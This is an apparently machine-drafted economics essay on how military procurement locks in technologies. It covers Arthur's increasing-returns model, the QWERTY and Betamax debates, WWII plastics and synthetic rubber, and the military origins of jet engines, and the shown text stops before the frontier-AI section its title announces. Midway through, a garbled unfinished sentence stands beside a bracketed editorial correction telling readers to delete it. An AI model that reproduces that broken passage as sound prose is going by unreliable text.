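# How wartime procurement shapes general-purpose technologies, and what this implies for defense contracts in frontier AI

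## What does it mean for military buying to lock in a technology?

Armed forces have often been the first large customers for technologies that later spread through the whole economy. Jet engines, integrated circuits, nuclear reactors and the computer networks that grew into the internet all received military money when they had few civilian buyers. Governments buy most heavily when they are fighting a war or preparing for one, and a rapid, large rise in military buying is called a procurement surge. A surge ends within years, but the factories, engineering experience, standards and contract terms it paid for can stay in use for decades. Economists and historians disagree about how often these have kept shaping an industry after the orders stopped. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because the US military buys frontier models, the most capable general AI models available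 at a given time, from an industry that is still young.

Many of the technologies in dispute are general-purpose technologies. As Ruttan (2008) explains in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, such a technology is used across many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Electric power and information technology are the standard examples. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its usual meaning in a 1995 paper, which argued that a few technologies account for a large share of productivity growth at any one time.

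The last of these features creates a problem for markets. The maker of a general-purpose technology gains when its customers invent new uses, and the customers gain when the maker improves the product, but neither side pays the other the full value of these gains. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that arm's-length dealing therefore yields too little innovation, too late. A large public buyer can make up part of this shortfall, and Ruttan held that military research and procurement had helped to develop most of the general-purpose technologies in which the United States leads. But a bad choice by that buyer also matters more for a general-purpose technology, because any quirk in it reaches every industry that builds on it.

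### Four things that can stay fixed

A military order for ten thousand engines may lock in things that outlast the engines. It may fix the design, meaning the basic technical arrangement that later versions refine rather than replace. It may also fix the set of suppliers, the firms that have learned to make the product and have the patents and customers. A surge in buying can also fix industrial capacity, in the form of plants, machine tools, trained workers and supplies of raw material. And it can fix rules, including technical standards, patent terms, contract clauses and safety requirements.

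Military buying can lock in a design, a firm's position, a plant or a contract clause, and any of these can last without the others. A government can spread a design while weakening the hold of the firm that invented it, for instance by requiring a second source, meaning another manufacturer able to make the same part. A plant can pass to a new owner and make something else. A clause drafted for one purchase can reappear in contracts for unrelated products. The statement that the military "locked in" a technology therefore combines several claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

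An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. The economic historian Paul David ties the idea to processes that are contingent and cannot simply be reversed, and *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) gives the formal definition. Lock-in is a narrower term for when an early choice persists because switching costs are too high, even if a rival might serve as well or better. Switching costs are the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing one technology or supplier with another.

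Neither word implies a bad result. David argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. In *Path Dependence*, David (2005) uses a separate term, "QWERTY-effects", for cases in which competition leaves a market stuck with an inefficient outcome.

David traced persistence to three conditions, which Puffert illustrates with railway gauge, the distance between the rails, in the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*. First, the parts of the system depend on each other technically, as wagons have to fit the track. Second, there are increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each new adopter makes the technology cheaper, better or more useful to the next. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Third, the investment is hard to reverse, because a company that changes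 gauge has to relay its track and rebuild or replace its rolling stock.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The standard account of the lock-in mechanism comes from the economist Brian Arthur. He published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), but had already worked it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

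Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each buys once and keeps what it bought. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B, and an observer who knows everything else about the market does not know the order in which they will arrive. Each technology improves with use, so a buyer's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects taste or circumstances, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adoptions. Suppose the preference is worth 10 and each earlier adoption adds 0.5:

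| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adoptions of A | 0.5 × earlier adoptions of B |
| Buyer who prefers B | 0.5 × earlier adoptions of A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adoptions of B |

A buyer who prefers B will still choose A once A's lead in adoptions is large enough to outweigh that preference. The threshold is the strength of the preference divided by the gain from each extra adoption, here 10 / 0.5 = 20. While the lead is 20 or less, buyers follow their own tastes, and the next buyer is equally likely to choose either technology. Once A leads by more than 20, both types of buyer choose A, every purchase widens the lead, and B never sells again. The reverse happens if B leads by more than 20. One technology will eventually pass the threshold and take the whole market, but knowing every buyer's preferences is not enough to predict which one.

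Suppose an army orders 25 units of A before any civilian buys. The next buyer who prefers B would get a payoff of 12.5 from A or 10 from B, and so chooses A, as does everyone afterwards. A smaller order favors A without guaranteeing that it wins. After an order of 15 units, civilian buyers still follow their tastes, but A needs a net gain of only six adoptions to cross its barrier while B needs 36, and A wins six times out of seven.

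The result gets harder to undo over time, as the lead grows. At a lead of 25, a subsidy of slightly more than 2.5 per unit would win back the next buyer who prefers B. At a lead of 100, the same buyer would need more than 40. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the excluded technology achieve nothing, while very large ones shift the whole market to it and drive out the other technology.

These results depend on each technology continuing to improve as more buyers adopt it. If improvement stops after the first fifteen adoptions, A's advantage can never exceed 7.5, so no military order can overcome a preference worth 10, and the two technologies share the market. If improvement stops after thirty adoptions, the order for 25 still tips the market, since A's advantage climbs to 15 while B's stays at zero. But A's advantage then stops growing, and a single later order for eleven units of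 B would end the lock-in by bringing the B-preferring buyers back permanently.

Arthur saw that many markets never tip toward a single technology. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as more dams are built, because builders take the best sites first. In cotton spinning, two kinds of machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted into the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range of cotton, and mills differed in the cotton they could get. In the model's terms, the mills had strong preferences and gained only modestly from joining the majority.

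### What a military buyer does that others do not

In Arthur's model, small chance events, such as who happens to arrive first, decide which technology wins. A procurement surge is large and deliberate, but it still fits the wider theory. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, allows for a dominant actor who chooses on purpose, provided that the actor's reasons gave little weight to the long-run consequences that interest us now. For example, a navy choosing a power plant for submarines is not thinking about the electricity grid of thirty years later. The best-known candidate for military lock-in is the light-water reactor, which the US Navy developed for submarines and which went on to dominate civilian nuclear power. Cowan (1990) argues that this was a case of lock-in in *Nuclear Power Reactors*.

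Military demand also affects the market in ways that ordinary demand does not. Most obviously, militaries tolerate high prices. An air force that needs to fly higher than its enemy will pay far more for performance than any airline would, so it buys the early units, when the technology is at its worst and most expensive. In the model, every buyer has to replace worn-out equipment immediately. Actual civilian buyers can keep the old machine and wait, and a technology that nobody will buy first may never get the adoptions that would make it good. A guaranteed order solves this problem by giving the supplier enough certainty about sales to invest in tooling, and by bringing the product to a point where cautious customers will consider it.

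State-financed plants cut costs for later buyers however few units have been sold. Once a plant exists, its owner will keep running it as long as that costs less than building and running a new plant for a rival process. A mandated standard gives a technology its lead in one step, rather than through many separate decisions, because contractors and their subcontractors all have to comply. Shared patents, which governments have sometimes demanded from competing firms in wartime, help more manufacturers make the same design, which strengthens the design's hold but weakens the original supplier's.

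None of this reaches civilian buyers unless the military and civilian versions share something, such as parts, production lines or engineers. If 25 military units improve the civilian product only as much as five civilian sales would, the effective lead is five, far short of the threshold of 20. A military requirement can easily be so unusual that the civilian industry learns very little from the work it funds.

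### The objection that someone would fix it

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, the most persistent critics of this reasoning, grant in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that history has lasting effects everywhere, but they deny that these effects usually amount to a mistake. Some persistence is harmless, as when a firm keeps its old machinery because running it costs less than buying and running new machinery. Some choices look regrettable later, but nobody could have known better when they were made. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only when people could have recognized and avoided the error at a reasonable cost, which they call third-degree path dependence.

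They expect such errors to be rare, because an avoidable loss gives someone a chance to profit by preventing it. The owner of a better technology can sell it cheaply to early adopters and earn the money back later. A large user can switch without waiting for anyone else. Buyers who foresee which technology the market will settle on can adopt it right away.

Liebowitz and Margolis criticize a simpler example from Arthur's 1989 article, which has only one type of buyer. Technology A is worth 10 to each of its first ten adopters, and 1 more to each adopter in every later group of ten. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 per group. Every buyer chooses A, although a hundred adopters would get 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which counts ten adopters too many, but the correction does not affect their argument.) If somebody owned B, that owner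 could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90, and B would need no further subsidy. Arthur's conclusion therefore depends on his assumptions that nobody owns the technologies and that buyers do not look ahead. His model with two types of buyer makes the same assumptions, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not how often it happens.

The history of the video recorder supports the critics. Sony's Betamax had the US market nearly to itself for almost two years. When RCA launched the rival VHS format there in 1977, its larger cassette could record for four hours, against Betamax's two. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax lost its head start because customers cared about recording time, even though they had strong reasons to use the same format as everyone else.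 Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a laboratory experiment with a similar result. In sixty runs of competition between platforms, the subjects never got stuck on the worse one, even when it began with a substantial lead. But the experiment did not involve the heavy, irreversible investments, such as factories, that make wartime cases interesting.

The most famous example on the other side, the QWERTY keyboard, is still too disputed to support a theory of wartime procurement. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, presented it as an inferior layout that survived because typists trained on the machines offices had, and offices bought the machines typists knew. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, answer that most claims for the rival Dvorak layout go back to August Dvorak's own writings, and that he supervised the US Navy study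 often cited as proof. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was a deliberate, creative design and part of an intellectual property strategy, which would leave less room for accident in its origins.

David's 1999 reply does not depend on them either. His main objection is that the argument is circular. Inferring that no better path existed from the fact that nobody has made money by switching assumes that markets correct their failures, which is the point in dispute. A firm works out what is profitable from its current position, and no single firm has reason to ask whether the whole industry would have done better on another path.

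David also argues that the burden of proof should fall on people who say the best technology won, because standard theory gives no reason to expect that outcome where learning or network effects drive adoption. Comparing only today's options also leaves out the costs already paid. At each step it may be cheaper to patch a poor system than to replace it, but the cost of the patches adds up. David's example was the roughly $300 billion he expected the world to spend on the millennium bug, a problem caused by two-digit year codes in old software.

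Robin Cowan's 1991 model of technologies of unknown merit gives another reason why nobody may step in. In the model, people learn how good a technology is only by using it. Once the market has settled on A, few people still try B, so entrepreneurs never get the evidence they would act on. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that in this model a planner who paid for more experiments could, in principle, do better than the market.

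On ordinary consumer markets the critics seem to me-too products, tapes and software to have the better of the exchange,

 

[Correction: the unfinished sentence above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

For ordinary consumer goods, the critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, have the stronger argument. David shifts the burden of proof without producing a case as clear as the video recorder. He also concedes that a single turning point followed by permanent lock-in is an idealization, since real industries pass through many turning points and suffer frequent shocks. The critics' argument is harder to apply to military buying, because their 1998 article limits it to markets. They write that where a state or its military controls the proceeds of production, the people who would gain from a change may have no enforceable way to pay for it, and poor arrangements can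 last. They had despots in mind, and a defense ministry that buys from private firms is a milder case because civilian customers remain free to choose.

A surge in military buying can nevertheless remove the profit motive on which the critics rely. In the example with one type of buyer, suppose the armed forces take thirty units of A before the civilians arrive. If payoffs keep rising at the same rate, the next hundred adopters will earn 1,750 in total from A, exactly what they would earn from B. The owner of B therefore no longer has a larger total gain to draw on when bidding for adopters. Those hundred adopters would not be making a mistake by choosing A, because the armed forces have already paid for its early learning. This is consistent with Arthur's remark that a technology's superiority is partly a result of its adoption.

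### The four-part test

Whether military buying fixed the choice of a technology is easier to test than whether that choice did harm, so it should be tested first. Cowan calls a technology superior if it would have brought the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive, and nobody can observe that for a technology that lost. Under the conditions in David's 1999 paper, several distinct paths must have been open, each of which would have lasted once taken, and the selection among them must not have depended on the consequences now at issue. Adding conditions for the military buyer's role and for switching costs makes four, and a case must meet all of them.

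1. A workable rival existed. It has to have been workable at the time, in the judgment of people who could have built or bought it. Liebowitz and Margolis rightly complain that nobody can refute a claim about how good an abandoned technology would have become after decades of investment.

2. Military demand tipped the choice. Civilian buyers, left alone, would probably have chosen differently or remained divided. If they were already moving toward the same option, the surge brought the date forward and left the direction alone.

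3. The choice outlasted that demand. While the armed forces are still the main customer, persistence shows only that they are still buying. The informative period begins when their share of sales falls and other buyers could go elsewhere.

4. Switching costs explain why it lasted. A technology may also survive because it is better, or because a law protects it. Evidence for lock-in would be buyers who examined a rival, found it as good or better, and stayed put because of the cost of retooling, retraining or recertifying.

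The test for lock-in applies separately to a technology's design, suppliers, industrial capacity and rules, since military buying can lock in some of these without the others. For example, a wartime design may persist after the firms that first made it have disappeared.

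## What did the Second World War do to plastics and synthetic rubber?

During the Second World War, the armed forces mostly bought plastics that private firms had already invented and begun to sell. By contrast, the US government chose the recipe for synthetic rubber, paid for the factories, owned them for more than a decade and then sold them. If wartime buying can lock in an industry, it was more likely to do so in rubber than in plastics.

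### Plastics before and after the war

Chemists at the British company ICI discovered polyethylene in 1933. The firm opened its first commercial plant in September 1939, expecting to sell the material as insulation for undersea cables. Polyethylene absorbs very little of a high-frequency signal, so it also suited the light, flexible cables that airborne radar needed. Military users soon took nearly all of it. DuPont and Union Carbide started making it in the United States in 1943. After the war, manufacturers made it into food containers, squeeze bottles and packaging film.

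DuPont put nylon stockings on sale across the United States in May 1940. By early 1942 the government was taking all nylon for parachutes, ropes and other military goods. When stockings returned to the shops after the war, newspapers reported "nylon riots" among the crowds waiting to buy them. Acrylic, the clear plastic sold as Plexiglas and Lucite, was used in aircraft canopies and gun turrets, and the Navy used PVC in place of rubber to insulate the wiring on its ships. *Employment Outlook in the Plastics Products Industry* (Swerdloff and Winegarden, 1948), a survey for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported that acrylic was by then used in lenses, dentures and furniture, and that vinyls, the family that includes PVC, were used in phonograph records, pipes and toys.

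All four materials were on the market before the United States entered the war, though some in tiny amounts. Histories usually put total US plastics output at 213 million pounds in 1939 and 818 million in 1945, but both numbers are approximate because they depend on what counts as a plastic. *1940 plastics* (2013), an online repost of an article from the period, gives 1939 figures that total 171 million pounds. It leaves out alkyds, resins used mainly in paints, which may account for the difference. The rate of growth is easier to confirm. Swerdloff and Winegarden valued the output of molded and laminated plastics at about $76 million in 1939 and $330 million in 1945. That is a slightly larger proportional increase than the usual tonnages imply, though some of it reflects higher prices.

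Plastics had been growing even faster before the war. According to *1938 plastics* (2013), an article from the same series, US output of non-cellulose plastics rose from 10 million pounds in 1927 to more than 160 million in 1936. That is about 36 percent a year, through the worst of the Depression, compared with about 25 percent during the war by the usual figures. Growth tends to slow as an industry gets bigger, so military orders may have made plastics grow faster than they otherwise would have. Some of the wartime growth also came from controls on competing materials. According to *1941* (2013), the government withdrew many metals from civilian use that year, and manufacturers used plastics instead.

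### Did idle factories push plastics into the home?

The evidence suggests that the plastics industry as a whole stayed busy after military orders ended in 1945. Swerdloff and Winegarden found that plastics molding and laminating firms had more jobs at the end of 1946 than at the wartime peak, and nearly three times as many as in 1939. Six months before Japan surrendered, Breskin (1945), in *Plastics' Future*, was already asking whether the industry could handle all the business that peace would bring. A year later, according to Scientific American's *Plastics in 1946* (1946), shortages of materials and equipment were still limiting production, and equipment would not have been short if much of the industry's machinery had been idle. Acrylic sheet better fits the familiar account in which firms looked for civilian uses because their plants were idle, since aircraft makers had been its main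 customers and suddenly needed far less of it.

The war left behind more machines and more people who knew how to run them, and neither was closely tied to military products. A press that molds instrument panels can mold combs once somebody pays for a new mold, which makes lock-in unlikely. Under the four-part test, metal, glass and wood were workable rivals to plastics in consumer goods. But civilian manufacturers were already moving to plastics before the war, and those who wanted to return to metal in 1946 did not face unusual switching costs. Military demand probably brought plastics into homes some years sooner, but there is little sign that it determined whether they would be adopted there.

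### Building a rubber industry in two years

Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. The United States lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). The US stockpile of rubber peaked that April at about 634,000 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), less than ten months' use at the 1941 rate.

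The US could have prepared in other ways, most simply by stockpiling more natural rubber. Field estimates that buying and storing as much natural rubber as the synthetic plants made during the war would have cost about $780 million, compared with some $2.2 billion to build those plants and run them for two years. That assumes growers would have sold the extra rubber at the prewar price of 20 cents a pound, a strong assumption for a purchase larger than all US imports in 1941. Another option was guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, recommended that the government subsidize 400,000 acres of it, enough for about 71,400 long tons a year. Congress didn't fund planting until March 1942, and guayule takes four years to mature.

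Synthetic rubber was the remaining option, and the government started late on that too. Jesse Jones, the banker who controlled federal lending, canceled a planned program in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on expensive plants without an emergency. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had begun building the plants for butadiene, the main ingredient.

The program followed a plan from Standard Oil of New Jersey. Standard had obtained American rights to several synthetic rubbers through patent-sharing deals with the German chemical company IG Farben. One of them, Buna S, was made of roughly three parts butadiene to one part styrene and worked in tires. Goodrich and Goodyear had developed their own synthetic rubbers, but Field writes that Standard used legal pressure to make Buna S the wartime standard. Officials renamed it GR-S, for "government rubber-styrene".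 Fifteen plants had to make rubber to the same specifications, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

The program included 51 plants and cost about $700 million to build. Besides the fifteen GR-S plants, ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) lists sixteen for butadiene, five for styrene and two for butyl, a rubber used in inner tubes. The government owned the plants and paid rubber, oil and chemical companies a fee to run them.

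GR-S output rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. Synthetic rubber made up 1 percent of the rubber in American products in 1941 and 85 percent in 1945 (Wilson, 1945, *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs to the War Production Board*). A history in American Affairs ranks the program among the country's most successful industrial policies.

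The economist Robert Solo was much less impressed. In *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, Solo (1959) points out that the program produced little more than a third of its target for 1943, the year in which planners expected the crisis. In 1944 surplus synthetic rubber piled up while the natural stockpile ran dangerously low. Manufacturers still needed natural rubber because GR-S generates more heat when it flexes, so they had to blend the two in most products and could not use GR-S at all in aircraft tires. The program was a great feat of construction, but its timing was poor, and Solo and Field both blame much of the delay on its plans for making butadiene.

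### Alcohol against petroleum

Manufacturers could make butadiene from petroleum, mostly by way of the refinery gas butylene, or from alcohol, which distillers could make from grain. Standard's plan relied entirely on petroleum. The alcohol process was simpler, and the Soviet Union had already used it. But federal planners believed they had no alcohol to spare until a Senate committee found some in the spring of 1942. Jones later told investigators, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." His agency then added about 220,000 tons of alcohol-based capacity to the program.

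Alcohol went on to supply most of the butadiene in the two years that mattered most. Solo gives the output of each route in short tons of 2,000 pounds:

| | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| From alcohol | 129,685 | 361,731 |
| From petroleum | 27,750 | 195,874 |
| Total | 157,435 | 557,605 |
| Alcohol's share | 82% | 65% |

The plants that made butadiene from alcohol opened sooner than those that used petroleum because they needed less equipment and simpler engineering. They at times ran at more than twice their rated capacity, while Phillips Petroleum's butadiene plant reached at most 60 percent in 1944. The petroleum plants also competed with refineries making high-octane aviation fuel for the same gases, equipment and workers, and the armed forces often wanted the fuel more urgently. Field doubts that the Normandy landings could have gone ahead in June 1944 without butadiene from alcohol.

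Alcohol's large early lead as a source of butadiene did not last. By the end of 1944, alcohol had yielded about 491,000 tons, against 224,000 from petroleum, but petroleum was already taking over. As demand for aviation fuel fell, cheaper butylene became available, and the government cut back the alcohol plants before the war ended. After the war, petroleum became the main source.

Field's explanation is mostly about the cost of raw materials. Petroleum plants were more expensive to build, but petroleum was cheaper than alcohol in the long run. Grain alcohol had looked cheap during the war because the country had huge farm surpluses left over from the Depression. By 1945, the government had already paid for the petroleum plants, so their high construction cost no longer counted against using them. Customers had nothing to relearn, since butadiene is the same chemical whether it comes from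 grain or oil. The alcohol plants' record gave GR-S producers no reason to prefer alcohol-based butadiene, so the increasing returns that drive Arthur's model were missing.

This is good evidence that wartime volume alone does not make a production process permanent. It is weaker evidence about military buying in general, because the government paid for both the alcohol and petroleum routes. Solo calculates that the program could have matched the output of its best wartime year by running the alcohol plants as hard as in August 1944, with only 163,000 tons of other capacity. The program built 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity. The government therefore funded the expensive early stage of the oil companies' process, which Standard wanted for the postwar market. This may have advanced the switch to petroleum by several years, but producers would probably have switched anyway because petroleum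 was the cheaper raw material.

### Sharing the patents

The companies agreed to pool their patents and technical knowledge so that disputes would not delay construction. The GR-S patents were royalty-free because Standard contributed its own and the government seized IG Farben's. For other parts of the process, the government paid a fixed royalty, which the patent holders divided among themselves.

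Solo thought this arrangement was sensible in an emergency but harmful afterwards. A company running a government plant received the same fee and royalty whether or not it improved the process, and it had to share anything it invented with its rivals. Congress ended the GR-S agreement in 1946, but the government then signed research contracts with much the same effect. By 1952 it had spent almost $41 million on rubber research, most of it at private companies.

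The best improvement of the period came from outside these contracts. GR-S becomes stronger and more flexible when the ingredients react at a lower temperature. Before the war Goodrich held nine patents on a complete process for making this "cold rubber", and it proposed using the process during the war. Officials refused because refrigeration equipment was scarce, and tire makers did not want to adjust their factories to another material. Goodrich still did nothing with the process after the war because, its researchers told Solo, their government contract would have stopped the company from profiting. Phillips had no such contract and hoped to enter the rubber business. It developed cold rubber from German research, and the government adopted it in 1949.

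Much the same happened with a way of adding oil to make tire rubber cheaper. Emmett Pfau, a young Goodrich chemist, had the idea but could not interest his managers, so he took it to General Tire. General Tire ran a plant for the US government but would have had to disclose the process if it used the process there, so it developed the process in Canada.

In his history, *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, Morris (2017) also judges the research effort a failure and concludes that competition does more for innovation than cooperation. Solo's cases support that view, but there are few of them, and Phillips had an unusually strong reason to invest because it expected to buy plants. The cases do show that the wartime contracts gave Goodrich a reason not to use a better process.

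The original recipe for GR-S was not locked in. Cold rubber was a workable alternative, and the cost of adjusting factories helped keep it out of use during the war. But it came into use within four years of the war's end, while the government still owned the plants.

The broader family of styrene-butadiene rubbers has lasted much longer, but its survival does not look like lock-in either. When natural rubber became available again, many buyers switched to it. By January 1950 government plants were making GR-S at an annual rate of only 217,000 tons, less than a third of 1945 output, according to a statement by President Truman (Truman Library, 1952). A 1948 law supported even that level by requiring manufacturers to use a minimum amount of synthetic rubber. Demand recovered with the Korean War, and by then GR-S had also improved. Solo cites estimates that treads made from the improved rubber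 lasted 10 to 30 percent longer than natural rubber treads.

The war most clearly created the capacity to make synthetic rubber on a large scale, using chemistry that was older and mostly European. During the war the synthetic rubber GR-S cost 36 cents a pound, while natural rubber had averaged about 10 cents in peacetime, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*. At those prices no private company would have built an industry of this size in the early 1940s.

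### Who got the plants

The government wanted to sell its synthetic rubber plants from 1946 but found few buyers for the main ones. In January 1950 Truman endorsed a plan to attract new companies by limiting how much capacity any one buyer could acquire and offering small firms easier terms. The Korean War intervened, and the Eisenhower administration dropped most of those safeguards. Congress passed a disposal law in 1953, and the main sales followed in 1955. Time reported that the 27 plants then on offer had cost about $500 million.

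Nearly all the winning bidders were companies that already ran the plants. The GR-S plants each received a single bid, from the current operator, except for one in Los Angeles that went to a subsidiary of Shell. Only Standard and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants. The eight butadiene plants had fifteen bidders, but all except one went to a company that had previously been involved in running the plant.

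Outsiders had good reasons not to bid. The operators had trained staff and years of experience. They had been free to design their own patented processes into publicly owned plants, and before the sale they announced that they would enforce those patents against any new owner. Standard alone listed 163 patents on butyl. A butadiene plant usually got its raw material from the refinery next door, so a new owner could end up depending on a competitor. Solo also raised the possibility that the companies had agreed not to bid against each other, but he had no direct evidence.

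Outside firms showed interest in plants whose products had other uses. Ten bid for a styrene plant, because the chemical industry already used styrene for many things. Most of the outside interest in butadiene came from chemical companies that expected to find new uses for it. GR-S went mainly into tires, and the tire companies that ran the GR-S plants were also its main customers.

This is the strongest case for lock-in in either industry. Other capable firms existed, but the operators kept their position when the government left, and their patents, experience and location made them hard to replace. It is doubtful, though, whether military demand determined which firms led. Standard held the key patents before the war, and the big tire companies already had the customers and their own research. Without the war, some of the same firms would probably have led the synthetic rubber industry,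 although perhaps with more competitors. Solo was writing only a few years after the sale, too soon to know whether the operators' advantage would last for decades.

Canada also paid private companies to run a government-owned rubber complex, at Sarnia in Ontario, but when no buyer appeared after the war, it set up a state-owned company, Polymer Corporation. Polymer hired its own staff, had taken over all operations by 1951, and then made a profit selling rubber in open competition. Canada had only one complex, and Solo did not think a single state company would have suited the whole American industry. But he thought one could have worked for the plants that found no buyers in 1946, which would have left the wartime operators with less of a head start in 1955.

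## Did military orders decide how jet engines developed?

The US government sold its rubber plants in the 1950s, but armed forces have never stopped buying jet engines. They paid for nearly all the early ones, and three of the most important airliner engines started out in bombers and military transports. Without military orders, airlines would probably have waited longer for jets. It is harder to show that military orders changed the kind of engine airlines adopted, or that those orders explain why so few companies can build jet engines.

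### Two ways to compress air

A turbojet draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards, which pushes the aircraft forwards. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor through a shaft.

A centrifugal compressor flings air outwards from a spinning wheel. It is sturdy and simple, but one wheel could raise the pressure only about fourfold, and it makes the engine wide. An axial compressor pushes air straight back through rows of small blades, with each row adding a little pressure. Designers can add rows without widening the engine, so axial engines can reach higher pressures and get more thrust from the same fuel. But early axial compressors stalled easily and sometimes broke.

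Britain worked on both axial and centrifugal designs. *The contributions of Power Jets Ltd to jet propulsion* (Feilden, 2016) traces this work to Alan Griffith, a government scientist who proposed a gas turbine for aircraft in 1926, and Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet who took up the subject in 1928. Griffith favored the axial compressor, while Whittle chose the centrifugal one, which was easier to build with existing technology. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, the Air Ministry decided that Whittle's engine would never have military value and refused a research grant in October 1936. Private investors financed the prototype, which first ran in April 1937. In Germany, the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel paid for Hans von Ohain's engine, also centrifugal, which powered the first jet flight in August 1939.

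Governments took over most of the funding once war was close. By the end of 1939 Germany was financing four jet engine programs, according to RAND's cost study *Military Jet Engine Acquisition*. The two German engines that went into large-scale production, the Junkers Jumo 004 and the BMW 003, both used axial compressors.

Historians disagree about what the German program shows. Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that the inventors were acting on aerodynamic theory, which predicted that propellers would fail near the speed of sound, a limit aircraft had not yet reached. He also thought Germany probably had the most comprehensive program. Hermione Giffard sees the German engines as a cheap substitute for better piston engines that Germany had failed to develop. According to Russell's review of Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, Germany's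 Jumo 004 jet engine took 700 hours to build, against 3,000 for a piston engine. But it needed an overhaul after 25 hours of running, while Britain's Welland could run for 150. Giffard argues that British and American firms cared less about wartime output and more about the industry they would have after the war.

Wartime production volume did not decide who led the jet engine industry. According to Professional Engineering's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, Rolls-Royce and de Havilland had built 745 jet engines by 1945, one-ninth of the combined output of Junkers and BMW, and American firms had built 296. Yet Britain and the United States dominated after the war. This is an imperfect test of early volume, because the Allies had bombed the German factories and then banned the work. Some of the expertise survived when BMW engineers moved to France and designed the axial Atar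 engine for the state company SNECMA.

American jet engine development began with Whittle's design. General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, learned of it in 1941 and arranged for General Electric (GE) to build it at the plant that made its turbochargers, which compress air for piston engines. The first American jet, the Bell XP-59A, flew in October 1942 but could not match the best piston fighters. The military paid GE to enlarge the centrifugal engine into the J33 and to develop an axial engine, the J35, at the same time.

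Military contracts paid for the shift to axial engines, but research also supported it. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of the government's Langley aeronautical laboratory, suggests that the laboratory's reports on compressor efficiency helped persuade American manufacturers to choose axial designs. By the early 1950s, engineers had learned to prevent the worst stalling in axial compressors by bleeding off air and adjusting the angle of the vanes. Axial compressors then replaced centrifugal ones in the more powerful jets.

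### From bombers to airliners

Pratt & Whitney, a leading maker of piston engines, estimated in 1946 that it was at least five years behind its competitors in jets. It spent heavily of its own money on an engine with two compressors, each driven by its own turbine and able to turn at its own speed. This engine, the J57, first ran in 1950 and produced 10,000 pounds of thrust, about twice as much as most engines of the time. The Air Force used it in the B-52 bomber and several fighters.

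Boeing used the airline version, the JT3C, in its 707. Pratt & Whitney kept the basic engine but lowered its operating temperature slightly so that it would last longer between overhauls, changed some materials, and added noise suppressors and thrust reversers. Airlines therefore got an engine whose early faults the Air Force had already found and paid to fix. In *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, Ruttan (2005) estimates that manufacturers and air forces needed more than a decade of practice before jets were efficient enough for American airlines.

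The next improvement, the turbofan, came from the airline business. A turbofan saves fuel and reduces noise by using a large fan to push some air around the core, which contains the compressor, the burners and the turbine that drives the compressor. GE tested a turbofan for airliners in 1957. Pratt & Whitney was skeptical until Boeing threatened to use GE's engine in the 707, and then added a fan to the J57 to make the JT3D. The Air Force later bought a military version of the JT3D.

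Military demand mattered more for the much larger fans that followed. In 1965 the Air Force chose GE to build the TF39 engine for its giant C-5 transport. The TF39 sent about eight times as much air around its core as through it. GE reused most of that core in the CF6 engine for the DC-10 airliner, but replaced the TF39's unusual fan with a simpler, quieter one and reduced the share of air that bypassed the core.

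GE reused another military core, from the F101 engine of the B-1 bomber, in the CFM56 airliner engine. GE and SNECMA removed the F101's afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for short bursts of speed. They also replaced its modest fan with a much larger one and added a new turbine to drive it.

The US government at first refused to let GE share the core with a French company, and agreed only after Presidents Nixon and Pompidou discussed it in 1973. It required GE to build the core in the United States, and the partners agreed to pay $80 million towards what the government had spent developing it. No one ordered the engine for nearly five years, until airlines chose it in 1979 to replace the engines on their DC-8s. The Air Force ordered it for tankers the following year. The partners eventually delivered more than 33,000 engines.

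| Military engine | Airline engine | First major airline orders | Start of airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| J57 | JT3C | Pan Am, 1955: 20 Boeing 707s | October 1958 |
| TF39 | CF6 | American and United, 1968: 55 DC-10s | August 1971 |
| F101 | CFM56 | United, Delta and Flying Tiger, 1979: new engines for DC-8s | April 1982 |

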